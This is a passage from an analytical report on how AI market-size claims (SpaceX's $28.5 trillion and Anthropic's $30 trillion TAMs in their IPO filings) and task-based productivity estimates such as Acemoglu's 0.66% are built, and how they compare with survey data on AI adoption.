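The result is what the shares might gain once adoption is complete. An investor has to discount that gain to find its value today, because money available now could earn a return in the meantime. At 8% a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth 1 / 1.08¹⁰, or about 46 cents, today. The delays, the 8% rate and the probability in this table are illustrative and don't come from Morgan Stanley.

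| Assumption | Value today |
|---|---|
| The full benefit starts at once | $13 trillion to $16 trillion |
| Half starts in year five and the rest in year ten | $7.4 trillion to $9.2 trillion |
| Nothing until year ten, then the full benefit | $6.0 trillion to $7.4 trillion |
| The same, with only a 50% chance that the benefit ever comes | $3.0 trillion to $3.7 trillion |

The last row is pessimistic, since companies that fell short of full adoption would probably still gain something. Even so, a reader who accepts the bank's $920 billion estimate in full can reasonably arrive at a quarter of the headline value.

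The table also assumes that companies keep the whole gain. If every supermarket chain cuts its costs, some will lower their prices to attract customers and the others will have to follow, so shoppers will get part of the benefit. This matters most in the sectors with the largest estimated gains relative to profits. Morgan Stanley calculated that AI could be worth more than 100% of expected 2026 profits in food and general retailing, where price competition is often fierce.

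The $920 billion estimate dates from the summer of 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, so full adoption of today's systems might well be worth more.

### How SpaceX reached $28.5 trillion

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. In May, it published the Form S-1 for its planned share sale. This form, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out a company's finances and risks. In it, SpaceX claimed to have found "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history". *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives a breakdown of this market.

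| Market | Claimed size a year |
|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | $760 billion |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion |
| Satellite broadband | $870 billion |
| Satellite mobile service | $740 billion |
| Space | $370 billion |

These sums cover the world except China and Russia. The total is about 1,500 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. The gap is widest in AI, a $26.5 trillion market in which SpaceX had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

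The smaller lines are easier to check, and they show how a TAM can grow. The trade magazine Via Satellite questioned four industry analysts for *Assessing SpaceX Finances, Addressable Market, and the AI Pitch Ahead of IPO*. One was Nathan de Ruiter of the consultancy Novaspace. Around 60% of the $370 billion comes from Novaspace's concept of "space-enabled solutions", which includes the value of food delivery, ride-hailing and other services that rely on satellite signals. De Ruiter pointed out that SpaceX might supply the infrastructure for such services but would not collect everything Uber's passengers pay. He added that the estimate could also be too low, because it reflects current market conditions and leaves out much of the growth expected in the next decade.

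Another of the four, Pierre Lionnet of Eurospace, objected to the connectivity lines, saying that the physics of communicating through satellites in low orbit puts 90% or more of that market out of reach. If he is right, the figure is larger than the whole market SpaceX could reach with its present technology.

De Ruiter found the AI number broader and "less clearly explained" than the others, though it makes up 93% of the total. Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* correctly states that a TAM is neither a forecast nor a valuation. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) suggests that companies are already fighting over $26.5 trillion of sales, but the article calls the sum a "potential market opportunity".

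### Counting wages as revenue

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would tell investors its total addressable market (TAM) was over $30 trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, explains that the reported method starts from all the work that AI models could do, rather than from what customers spend on software. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Nolan that the market is then "essentially the labor market for that work output".

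Fred Hickey, a critic quoted in the article, called the $30 trillion figure absurd because the whole US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. World output is a slightly fairer comparison because Anthropic sells in many countries, and $30 trillion is about a quarter of it. Pay makes up only about half of world output, so if the TAM consists of wages, it is roughly half of everything people earn from work. To collect it as revenue, Anthropic would need AI to do that work, customers to choose its models every time, and prices as high as the wages they replace.

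The last condition is the least realistic, as the letting office shows. Wages for all the work that software could do there came to $124,800 a year, or about $1.25 billion for 10,000 offices. A vendor using the wage method would give $1.25 billion as its TAM, instead of the $24 million it would earn by charging each office $2,400, which is less than 2% of the wages. But no owner would pay $124,800 for software that saves $124,800. At $60,000 the owner would have a good reason to buy, until a rival offered the same service for $10,000. With enough rivals, the price falls towards the cost of running the software, and most of the saving goes to the offices and their customers.

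Brunicki raised the same problem for Anthropic, which could lose market share to specialised products built on cheaper open-source models. A company can charge more while its model is clearly better than the others, and some customers will pay extra for speed no human worker could match. Low prices can also increase sales. But if AI does a task for a tenth of the old wage, customers have to buy ten times as much of that work before revenue equals the wages AI replaced.

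The wage method also doesn't count work that is worth doing only when it is very cheap. A tenant might pay 50 cents to have software check a lease but would never hire a lawyer to do it. So $30 trillion isn't a strict maximum for AI revenue, though it is far more than one seller could expect.

Earlier share offerings both overstated and understated companies' potential markets, according to Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math*. In 2019 Uber claimed a market of $5.7 trillion, which one commentator said amounted to nearly every journey in 175 countries, including those on public transport. The office-rental company WeWork claimed $1.6 trillion the same year and later withdrew its offering. Amazon's 1997 prospectus described only the $90 billion world book market, so an investor who took that as the limit would have missed nearly everything Amazon went on to sell.

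### What the law asks of a market estimate

An independent accountant must audit the annual financial statements in a prospectus, but the audit doesn't cover market estimates such as a TAM, and the SEC doesn't vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, carries the usual notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. It also directs buyers to the risk factors, which begin on page 26 and in which the company must list what could go wrong. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the filing misstates an important fact or omits one needed to keep the rest from being misleading.

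US law also has a "safe harbour" that protects companies from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they print meaningful warnings beside them. Congress created it in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 but excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. An older SEC rule does cover a first prospectus, but only for statements made in good faith and with a reasonable basis. It isn't obvious that either would apply to a TAM, which can be read as a claim about how large a market is now. Market estimates also have no scale of certainty like the one oil companies must use when they report reserves.

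The SEC has penalized a company over its market estimate at least once. According to Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market*, the SEC fined the biotech company Zymergen $30 million in September 2024 for misleading investors in its IPO, partly because Zymergen had based its market size on assumptions the SEC considered unreasonable. Zymergen had claimed a market of only $1 billion a year. It sold about $530 million of shares in 2021 and went bankrupt two years later.

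Vested Finance writes that Anthropic's $30 trillion figure is now in a filing too, and adds that this is not an accusation. The Zymergen case depended on the quality of the assumptions, so size alone does not determine whether an estimate is lawful. Dorothy Lund, a professor at Columbia Law School, told Axios that the SEC should in theory question exaggerated claims but was "very unlikely" to do so with SpaceX. Investors therefore have to examine the assumptions without much help from the regulator.

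### Whether investors are misled

Brunicki, a venture capitalist, expects professional investors to treat Anthropic's TAM as a kind of mission statement and to build their own models from its contracts, products and current markets. Brunicki thinks individual investors are more likely to take the number at face value. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the window experiment, in which "up to" hardly changed what homeowners expected to save. If Brunicki is right, the difference would matter a good deal for SpaceX, which planned to sell an unusually large share of its stock to individuals.

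Professionals can know that a TAM is a maximum and still pay a high price, because a small chance of a very large market can be worth a lot. The chance needed to justify the price depends on the market. Suppose, for illustration, that SpaceX's AI business had to justify the whole $1.75 trillion valuation the company was seeking. Suppose also that investors want a return of 8% a year, and that in ten years the business keeps 20% of its revenue as profit and is worth 20 times that profit.

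1. In ten years the business must be worth $1.75 trillion × 1.08¹⁰, or about $3.8 trillion.
2. At 20 times profit, that takes a yearly profit of about $190 billion.
3. At a 20% margin, that takes revenue of about $945 billion, which is 3.6% of the $26.5 trillion AI market.
4. If the business has only a one-in-ten chance of success and is otherwise worthless, success has to mean ten times as much revenue, or 36% of the market.

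Even a 3.6% share of the claimed market is 50 times SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. If the true market is a tenth of the claimed size, the business needs 36% of it when success is certain, and more than the entire market when the odds of success are one in ten. The argument from small chances is sound, but it works only if the market estimate is roughly right. It also requires a probability of success and a market share, which a TAM doesn't provide.

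Sellers also can't all capture the same market. SpaceX and Anthropic both include AI for business in their market sizes, so much of the same work probably appears in both totals. Each company's price might look reasonable alone, while the prices of SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together imply more purchases than customers will make.

The evidence that such figures raise prices is mostly opinion. Asked about the $1.75 trillion valuation, de Ruiter told Via Satellite that the TAM assumptions were "doing much of the heavy lifting". Lionnet thought the space and satellite businesses alone might be worth $40 billion to $60 billion, or slightly more, so over 90% of the price would depend on AI and other hopes. A person familiar with SpaceX's finances told Reuters that anyone who valued only the businesses they could see would not come close to the market's price. These comments suggest that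 buyers were paying for a future in AI. They might have paid as much if SpaceX had never published a TAM, since they could read about AI's prospects elsewhere.

The share price hasn't settled the matter either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put SpaceX's value at around $2 trillion in October, when it announced its first profit as a public company, driven by the AI business. The profit came sooner than Lionnet had expected and supports the decision to bet on AI, but some of the money probably came from renting computing power to Anthropic. That income belongs to the $2.4 trillion infrastructure line and does little to confirm the $22.7 trillion.

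Investors' reactions to ordinary revenue figures can be measured at least roughly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue, which had grown by 45% in three months but more slowly than before. Researchers could look for a similar movement on the day the $30 trillion figure became public. This would be harder for SpaceX, because its TAM appeared among hundreds of pages of other news. A better test would show investors the same prospectus with and without the TAM and ask what they would pay.

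*Anthropic prepares IPO pitch centered on a $30 trillion AI market* (Chang, 2026) reports that Anthropic hoped to use the $30 trillion figure to support both a high valuation and continued heavy spending on infrastructure. The spending is much more certain than the market. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

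The accounts need careful reading too. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also gives a net loss of $80.7 billion in its headline, and both figures cover the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz explains that the loss arose because the company's rising value forced it to revalue notes that investors could turn into shares, and that its cash flow was positive.

*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows how an investor can judge Anthropic's reported $2 trillion price from revenue alone. If the third quarter's slowdown continues and next year's revenue is about $82 billion, a buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year over ten years, less than the roughly 5% on a US government bond. If revenue instead grows at the slowest rate measured from the filing and reaches about $193 billion, the buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year. Both cases assume that revenue then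 grows as fast as revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, did in its best ten years after reaching $60 billion.

In August, Anthropic was reportedly aiming for almost $200 billion in yearly sales by the end of the decade. In the second case, it would nearly reach that figure next year with less than 1% of its claimed market.

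## Converting an upper bound into an expected effect

An investor who knows the size of a market still needs a market share and a probability to estimate one company's sales. A figure such as McKinsey's 57% of work hours needs similar additions before anyone can plan around it. The usual way to add them is to multiply four factors:

**expected effect by a date = share technically feasible × share worth the cost × share adopted by then × net saving per task**

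The letting office's numbers fit this formula. Software could do 60 of the office's 100 weekly hours of work, 25 of those 60 were worth the cost, the staff used AI for 15 of the 25, and this saved 5 of the 15. The saving was therefore 60% × 42% × 60% × 33% = 5% of hours.

Each factor is a share of what the previous one left over, which is easy to forget when the factors come from different studies. Suppose a survey finds that 30% of all office workers use AI. Some of the others don't use it because it costs too much, so an analyst who multiplies that 30% by a "worth the cost" share subtracts those people twice. The last factor also depends on what the starting figure measures. The 57% counts hours that machines could take over, while an exposure score based on the 2023 rubric counts tasks that AI could do in half the time.

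| Factor | Useful evidence | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Technically feasible | Tests of AI on whole pieces of real work, or task ratings if there are no tests | Using ratings of an old model |
| Worth the cost | Vendors' prices, setup and checking costs, pay for the same work | Assuming that every firm builds its own system |
| Adopted by the date | Surveys of use at work, the spread of earlier technologies | Counting someone who tried AI once as an adopter |
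| Net saving | Trials that time the work with and without AI | Stopping the clock before anyone has checked the result |

Success rates and working time can change the first factor a lot. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated how much of a worker's day Claude could complete successfully, by weighting each task's success rate by the time the task takes. Data entry workers scored near the top. People used Claude for only two of their nine tasks, but it does well at the one that fills most of their day. Microbiologists scored lower than a simple count of tasks would give them, because Claude covered half of their tasks but not the long hours with laboratory equipment.

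### From 57% of hours to 3.4%

The values below for the last three factors are made up to show the arithmetic.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically feasible | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Worth the cost | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Adopted by the date | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Net saving | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| **Hours saved** | **0.4%** | **3.4%** | **19%** |

In a 40-hour week, that is about 10 minutes, 80 minutes or nearly 8 hours. None of the middle values is especially pessimistic, but together they reduce the headline figure by 94%.

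The range from 0.4% to 19% is too wide if the factors are independent. If each factor has a 10% chance of falling below its low value, the chance that all three do is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A low value for one factor usually occurs with a middling or high value for another.

A rough correction uses the ratios between the values. Each low value is half the middle one, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69. If the factors are independent, the analyst squares the three logarithms, adds them and takes the square root, which gives 1.2. The analyst then divides the middle result by about 3.3 (e^1.2), so the low end becomes 1% instead of 0.4%. The same steps give a high end of about 9% instead of 19%. If the low and high values for each factor enclose 80% of its likely outcomes, then 1% to 9% encloses roughly 80% of the likely outcomes for the product.

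But the factors probably aren't independent. A more reliable model makes more tasks worth the cost, leads more firms to adopt it and leaves less to correct, so high values tend to occur together and the true range lies somewhere between the two. Firms usually start with the tasks that save the most time, though, so wider adoption can lower the average saving. An analyst with a view on AI progress can account for much of this by estimating one set of factors for slow progress and another for fast progress, and giving each a probability.

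The last step converts hours into output. If workers use the freed 3.4% of hours as productively as the rest, the same workforce produces 1 / (1 − 0.034) times as much, or about 3.5% more. If half of the freed time goes to longer breaks and extra meetings, the gain is about 1.7%. If employers cut the hours and the people affected find no other work, output doesn't rise, although the employers' costs fall. Ideally the analyst also weights hours by pay, since an hour of a surgeon's time usually adds more to measured output than an hour of a receptionist's.

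### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu circulated in 2024. It puts the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) from AI at "no more than" 0.66% in total over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in economics by which the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of output affected multiplied by the average cost saving there. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out Acemoglu's four inputs:

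1. Tasks exposed to AI account for 19.9% of GDP. The estimate comes from the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
2. AI is profitable for 23% of those tasks. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks, the share that *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a table of published estimates, also gives for Acemoglu.
3. AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by 27%. This is the average from two experiments, one on writing by professionals (40%) and one on customer service (14%).
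4. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks. TFP counts capital as well as labour, so a saving on labour alone has to shrink by this proportion.

These inputs multiply to 0.70%, slightly more than the published result. A labour share of about 53% would give 0.66%, so the most likely explanation is that Acemoglu revised that input between versions. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to less than 0.53% because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. Many later uses will involve harder tasks, where success depends on context and has no clear measure.

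Acemoglu does not include a separate factor for adoption. He in effect assumes that every firm for which AI is profitable will be using it within ten years, which is generous. The result is small because of the 23% factor.

### Where the 23% comes from

Maja Svanberg and four colleagues produced that number in *Beyond AI Exposure*, which estimates the cost of computer vision task by task. They identified 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be to keep the job, and estimated the data and computing a system would need to match that accuracy. They then added engineering costs of $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, and compared the five-year total with what firms of different sizes pay people for the same work.

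Their example is a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A perfect system would save about $14,000 a year, or roughly $65,000 over five years at the 5% discount rate the team used. The cheapest setup they considered, with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, would cost about $720,000 over the same period.

Visual tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in US businesses. The visual tasks worth automating accounted for 0.4%, which is 23% of pay for visual tasks when calculated from the unrounded figures. Changing one cost assumption at a time raised that share to at most 33%. Even with the cheapest setup for every task, the share was only 49%, because so many firms have just a few people doing any given task. When the team assumed that one system would serve the whole economy, the share rose to 88%.

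So the 23% applies when each firm pays for its own system. A letting office that wants AI to draft emails buys a subscription instead, and its share of the development cost is tiny. Svanberg's team expected their economics to apply to language models too, because a model still has to learn a firm's products and records, and they doubted that one vendor could win over most of a market. But they acknowledged that language systems transfer between settings much better than vision systems do. For chatbots and office agents, 23% was probably too low when Acemoglu used it. He also applied it to a whole decade, although it was an estimate of what was cost-effective at the time.

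Acemoglu's gain would be about 2.5% with 88% in place of 23%, and about 0.3% with the 11% from the successor study by Li and colleagues. Choosing between these two studies, which cover the same technology and share four authors, can therefore change the result by a factor of eight.

### Four estimates from similar inputs

Other economists have used much the same method and estimated gains at least ten times as large. Haskel and Corrado call the method "task accounting", and report that estimates of AI's effect on labour productivity range from 0.12 percentage points a year (Acemoglu) to 3.5 (McKinsey). Acemoglu's number is higher here than the 0.07 above because labour productivity, which is output per hour of work, is calculated without the fourth step.

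The table puts four estimates on that basis. Entries marked with an asterisk are rough because they don't appear in the originals and were calculated backwards from the published results.

| Estimate | Share of work exposed | Share of that in use after ten years | Saving on that work | Extra labour productivity growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.12 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 1.2 points* |
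| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 25% | 100% | about 55%* | just under 1.5 points |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 11%* | 100% | about 80% | 1.8 points |

Exposure accounts for about half of the difference between Aghion and Bunel's estimate and Acemoglu's. Their 60% exposure figure comes from a study that rates the abilities a job requires rather than its tasks. It also isn't a share of GDP, but they assume the exposed share of GDP would be similar as long as exposed work isn't concentrated in a few industries. Their result is 0.68 points of TFP growth a year. Their range of 0.07 to 1.24 has the stacking problem again, because it uses the lowest published value for every factor at one end and the highest at the other.

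Their 50% for profitable tasks is harder to defend. They start from the 23%, note that computing has become about 22% cheaper each year, and read the share ten years later off one of Svanberg's charts. But that chart shows what happens when the cost of the *whole system* falls, including data and engineers. Svanberg's team reached only 49% even with free computing, free data and much lower engineering costs, so cheaper computing alone could not raise the share to 50%. Shared services could, so 50% may still be about right, though for a different reason.

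Aghion and Bunel's 40% saving depends on the evidence they chose. They include an experiment with programmers (56%) that Acemoglu left out because its task was too narrow, and for customer service they use the gain after a few months (25%) instead of the first month's 14%. Using the later figure seems right for a ten-year estimate. They also treat a rise in productivity as an equal cut in cost, which slightly overstates the saving, because someone who handles 25% more enquiries an hour spends 20% less time on each.

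Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, economists at Goldman Sachs, published their estimate in March 2023. They counted 13 of O\*NET's 39 general work activities as exposed, up to a middling level of difficulty, and excluded jobs done mostly outdoors or by physical labour. A quarter of US work tasks qualified, close to Acemoglu's fifth. The two results differ mainly because of adoption. The Goldman figure applies to the ten years "following widespread adoption", so it includes no deduction for firms that find AI too expensive or too much trouble, and that alone makes the result more than four times as large. The rest of the difference comes from a saving per task about double Acemoglu's. Hatzius and his colleagues warned that the timing was hard to predict and that the boost could be much smaller or larger.

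Apart from assuming universal adoption, Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reaches a high estimate mainly because of its large saving per task. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken with and without AI, which gave an average time reduction of about 80%, or a fivefold speed-up. The method uses the natural logarithm of the speed-up, so a task done five times as fast counts as 1.61, six times Acemoglu's 0.27. The share of work is smaller than in the other estimates because tasks that rarely appeared in the conversations counted as zero. Replacing the 80% with Acemoglu's 27% would lower the estimate from 1.8 points to about 0.35.

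On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, Claude's time estimates ranked the tasks almost as well as the developers' own estimates did (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.50). But Claude had no record of what people did after closing the chat, such as checking a reference or rewriting a paragraph. Anthropic noted that controlled trials had typically found smaller savings, from 14% to 56%, and in some cases a loss of time.

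The cutoff for rare tasks matters even more. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations, it chose a cutoff that reproduced the 1.8 points. Including tasks with as few as 15 conversations raised the result to about 5 points a year. Multiplying each saving by Claude's success rate lowered the 1.8 to 1.2 for the chat product and to 1.0 for businesses that connect Claude to their own software.

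Anthropic called the 1.8 points an exercise, "not a prediction", because it assumed that everyone would adopt AI within ten years and that the models would never improve. The first assumption makes the result too high and the second makes it too low. Acemoglu presented his result as a ceiling, but it is a ceiling only for readers who accept the 23%.

### What the multiplication leaves out

All four estimates are based on the technology available when they were made, at least for the share of work exposed. That is risky over ten years and can be risky over one. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3%, more than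 16 times as high. Two other leading models in the same announcement scored about 21%, so the choice of current model can double the first factor.

A jump like this changes the other factors too. Suppose checking an agent's work costs a client 10% of the project's price, and a failed attempt means paying a person the full price. At a 2.5% success rate, the client saves an average of 2.5% of the price but spends 10% on checking, so a sensible client wouldn't adopt the agent. At 41.3%, the client saves about 31% after checking, before paying for the AI. The index covers only remote work, so its 41.3% can't replace McKinsey's 57%, which includes robots. But an estimate of AI's effect on computer-based work in 2030 needs a forecast of what AI will be able to do that year, with a range, rather than last year's test result.

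The formula also treats each task as if it could speed up independently of the others. An agent in the letting office who answers emails instantly still can't let more flats than they have time to show. Anthropic modelled this with a number for how easily workers can shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up. When workers couldn't shift easily, the slow tasks held back the rest, and the estimated gain fell from 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9. Adding success rates brought it to 0.8 for the chat product and 0.6 for business connections. When workers could shift easily, the gain rose to between 2.2 and 2.6. Nobody knows which case is closer for most jobs, though the letting example suggests that many have at least one task that can't be put off. A bottleneck can benefit workers, because the part of the job that AI can't do becomes more valuable.

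The estimates also leave out work that doesn't exist yet. Better research may be the largest omission, because a tool that helps scientists find new materials or medicines can raise growth for as long as the discoveries continue. Aghion and Bunel exclude it from their estimate and add that someone still has to test the discoveries in a laboratory. Acemoglu excludes it because the benefits may take more than ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on an economics blog, objects that if large gains arrive in years 10 to 15, Acemoglu's paper is misleading even though its wording is defensible. This is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes the 0.66% as AI's total effect, but a weaker one of the paper, which gives its horizon in the abstract. New tasks can also be harmful. Acemoglu's example is designing algorithms for online manipulation, which can add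 to measured GDP while leaving people worse off.

Demand matters most when someone converts hours into jobs. If AI cuts the hours needed per letting by 20% and lower fees bring in 25% more lettings, total hours stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The 3.4% in the worked example is a saving on today's amount of work, and the number of people employed could rise or fall.

Aghion and Bunel also avoid these omissions by looking at earlier technologies instead of tasks. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States when computers and the internet spread after 1995. These figures already reflect bottlenecks, new products and extra demand. But they can't show that AI will have a comparable effect, or when its boom will start. Electricity took about thirty years to boost productivity, because factories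 had to replace the central shaft that drove all their machines before they could rearrange the floor.

### Forecasts with dates

An upper bound and a forecast can be far apart even when the same economists make both. In Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, who co-wrote the 2023 estimate, keep the 1.5 points a year for widespread adoption. But Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) reports that they expected AI to add only 0.1 points to US growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034.

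They gave two main reasons for the gap. Their ordinary growth forecasts already included some technological progress, so adding all of AI's effect would count part of it twice, and productivity growth from older sources tends to slow down. They were also cautious about timing, because past technologies showed up in economic data only after about half of affected businesses had adopted them. The forecast is three years old and assumed much weaker AI than firms can buy now, which is a good reason to think it is too low or too late.

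The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth* builds adoption into its estimates by combining exposure, measured savings and likely adoption rates with a model of how industries buy from one another. It estimates that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. A sequel, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, updates the adoption paths and gives 0.4 to 1.3 points for labour productivity growth in the countries with the most exposed industries. That range covers three scenarios and has no known probability of containing the actual result.

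Haskel and Corrado start from investment in software, research and data rather than from tasks. According to the abstract of a 2026 talk by Haskel, published by the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery, their central estimate is that AI will raise annual US labour productivity growth "by as much as 1 percentage point" and Europe's by about 0.3 points. The wording leaves it unclear whether the 1 point is a central estimate or a maximum.

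Allowing for partial adoption, most of these estimates are between 0.4 and 1.3 points a year for the United States, a much narrower range than the full 0.12 to 3.5. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) point out that the spread depends on the modelling framework and its assumptions. The worked example's 3.4% of hours, spread over ten years, comes to about 0.35 points a year, a little below the narrower range, while its high case comes to about 2. For a ten-year plan, 0.4 to 1.3 is a more sensible starting point than either Acemoglu's number or Anthropic's. Most of the savings used in these estimates come from trials of AI that is now several generations old, so the upper half of the range deserves more weight.

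Even a dated forecast of AI's contribution to growth is hard to score, because nobody can observe what growth in 2034 would have been without AI. The Chicago Fed's 2026 survey avoided this problem by asking about total growth, so the national accounts will eventually show whether its median forecast of 2.5% a year was right.

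## Checking the estimate against actual use

Long before any effect on growth is clear, surveys and usage records show whether people are using AI. A reader can compare an estimate of potential with this adoption data, provided both numbers count the same thing. A quarter of US businesses now use AI, and McKinsey puts the technical potential at 57% of work hours. Dividing the first figure by the second doesn't show that the country has reached 44% of its potential, because the first counts businesses and the second counts hours.

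### Firms, workers, tasks and hours

Suppose two of the three people in the letting office use AI. It helps them write advertisements, summarise inspection notes and answer a third of the emails, and it translates notices on its own. With the time shares given earlier, that comes to the 15 hours a week in the first example.

| What the analyst counts | Result for the office |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI at all | 100% |
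| Workers who use it | 67% |
| Tasks for which someone uses it | 40% |
| Hours of work done with it | 15% |
| Hours handed over entirely | 2% |

Only the last two rows are in the same unit as the 60 hours that software could do. The 15% includes work that people do with AI's help, while the 2% is work they no longer do themselves.

Even a count of hours is weak evidence of how much people depend on AI. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which measures the use of coding agents on the software-sharing site GitHub, points out that a usage record doesn't show that a worker has come to rely on the tool.

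The measured rate of AI use also depends on how firms are weighted. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a US Census Bureau working paper, 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but the share was 32% when each firm counted in proportion to its number of employees. The 32% is the share of workers whose firm used AI, not the share who used it themselves.

### What the surveys ask

Several surveys cover late 2025 and 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest figure from the Census Bureau's business survey. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) covers US employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys of firms and individuals at the end of 2025.

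| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | Businesses | AI in any business function | 25% |
| Census Bureau, end of 2025 | Businesses | AI in any business function | 18% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees | AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees | AI at work every day | 16% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individuals | Generative AI for work | 41% |

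Gallup's two figures, 53% and 16%, come from the same employees in the same quarter. Someone who asked a chatbot for help with a leaving speech in March counts towards the 53%. The 16% is a better guide to how work has changed, though it doesn't show how much of the day those employees spend with AI.

The share of businesses using AI is lower than the share of employees using it, partly because most businesses are small and small ones use AI less. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using it. Employees may also use AI without the knowledge of the person who answers the survey for their company.

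Changing a survey's question can move the reported rate of AI use as much as a year or two of real growth. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A letting agent who used a chatbot only for emails could truthfully have answered no. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking whether the business used AI in any of its functions. The change almost doubled reported use, according to the trade publication TechInformed. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, from the St. Louis Fed, likewise concludes that differences between the results of business surveys come mostly from how each survey measures use.

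This makes it easy to draw a misleading chart. A Federal Reserve (2026) note reports that about 9% of firms used AI by mid-2025, so a line from that figure to today's 25% shows use almost tripling in a year and a half. With the new wording at both ends, use rose from 18% to 25% in about a year. That is still fast, but much slower than the chart shows.

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in six months, which gives a short-range forecast that can be checked against actual use. The latest figure, 28.2%, is almost certainly the total share of businesses that expect to be using AI, although Lichtenberg writes that "another 28.2%" expect to, which would take the total above half. Actual use is 2.3 points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier, so they must have predicted about 22.7%. That matches the 20% to 23% that the Census Bureau reported in the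 spring for the share expecting to use AI, which suggests that the survey figure is a total. An estimate of adoption in mid-2027 could start from 28% and allow for businesses having been slightly too cautious last time.

### Anthropic's measure of observed exposure

Surveys of businesses don't show which tasks people use AI for. Anthropic can see this for its own models, and two of its economists used that data in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), published in March. They calculated observed exposure in four steps:

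1. They took the O\*NET tasks of about 800 occupations and kept those that the 2023 ratings classed as exposed, with or without added software.
2. They counted a task as covered if it appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude.
3. They gave a covered task full weight if Claude did it automatically and half weight if Claude helped a person do it.
4. They averaged each occupation's tasks by the time workers spend on them, and then averaged occupations by employment to get broad groups.

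For computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings gave a theoretical exposure of 94%, while observed exposure was 33%. Programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry workers reached 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, scored zero because their tasks rarely appeared in the data.

The 33% is probably too high as an estimate of the share of hours in computing work that Claude does. Once enough people anywhere use Claude for a task, the task counts as covered for the whole occupation, including people who have never tried it. In the letting office, all 15 hours of email would count, although the staff use AI for only 5 of them.

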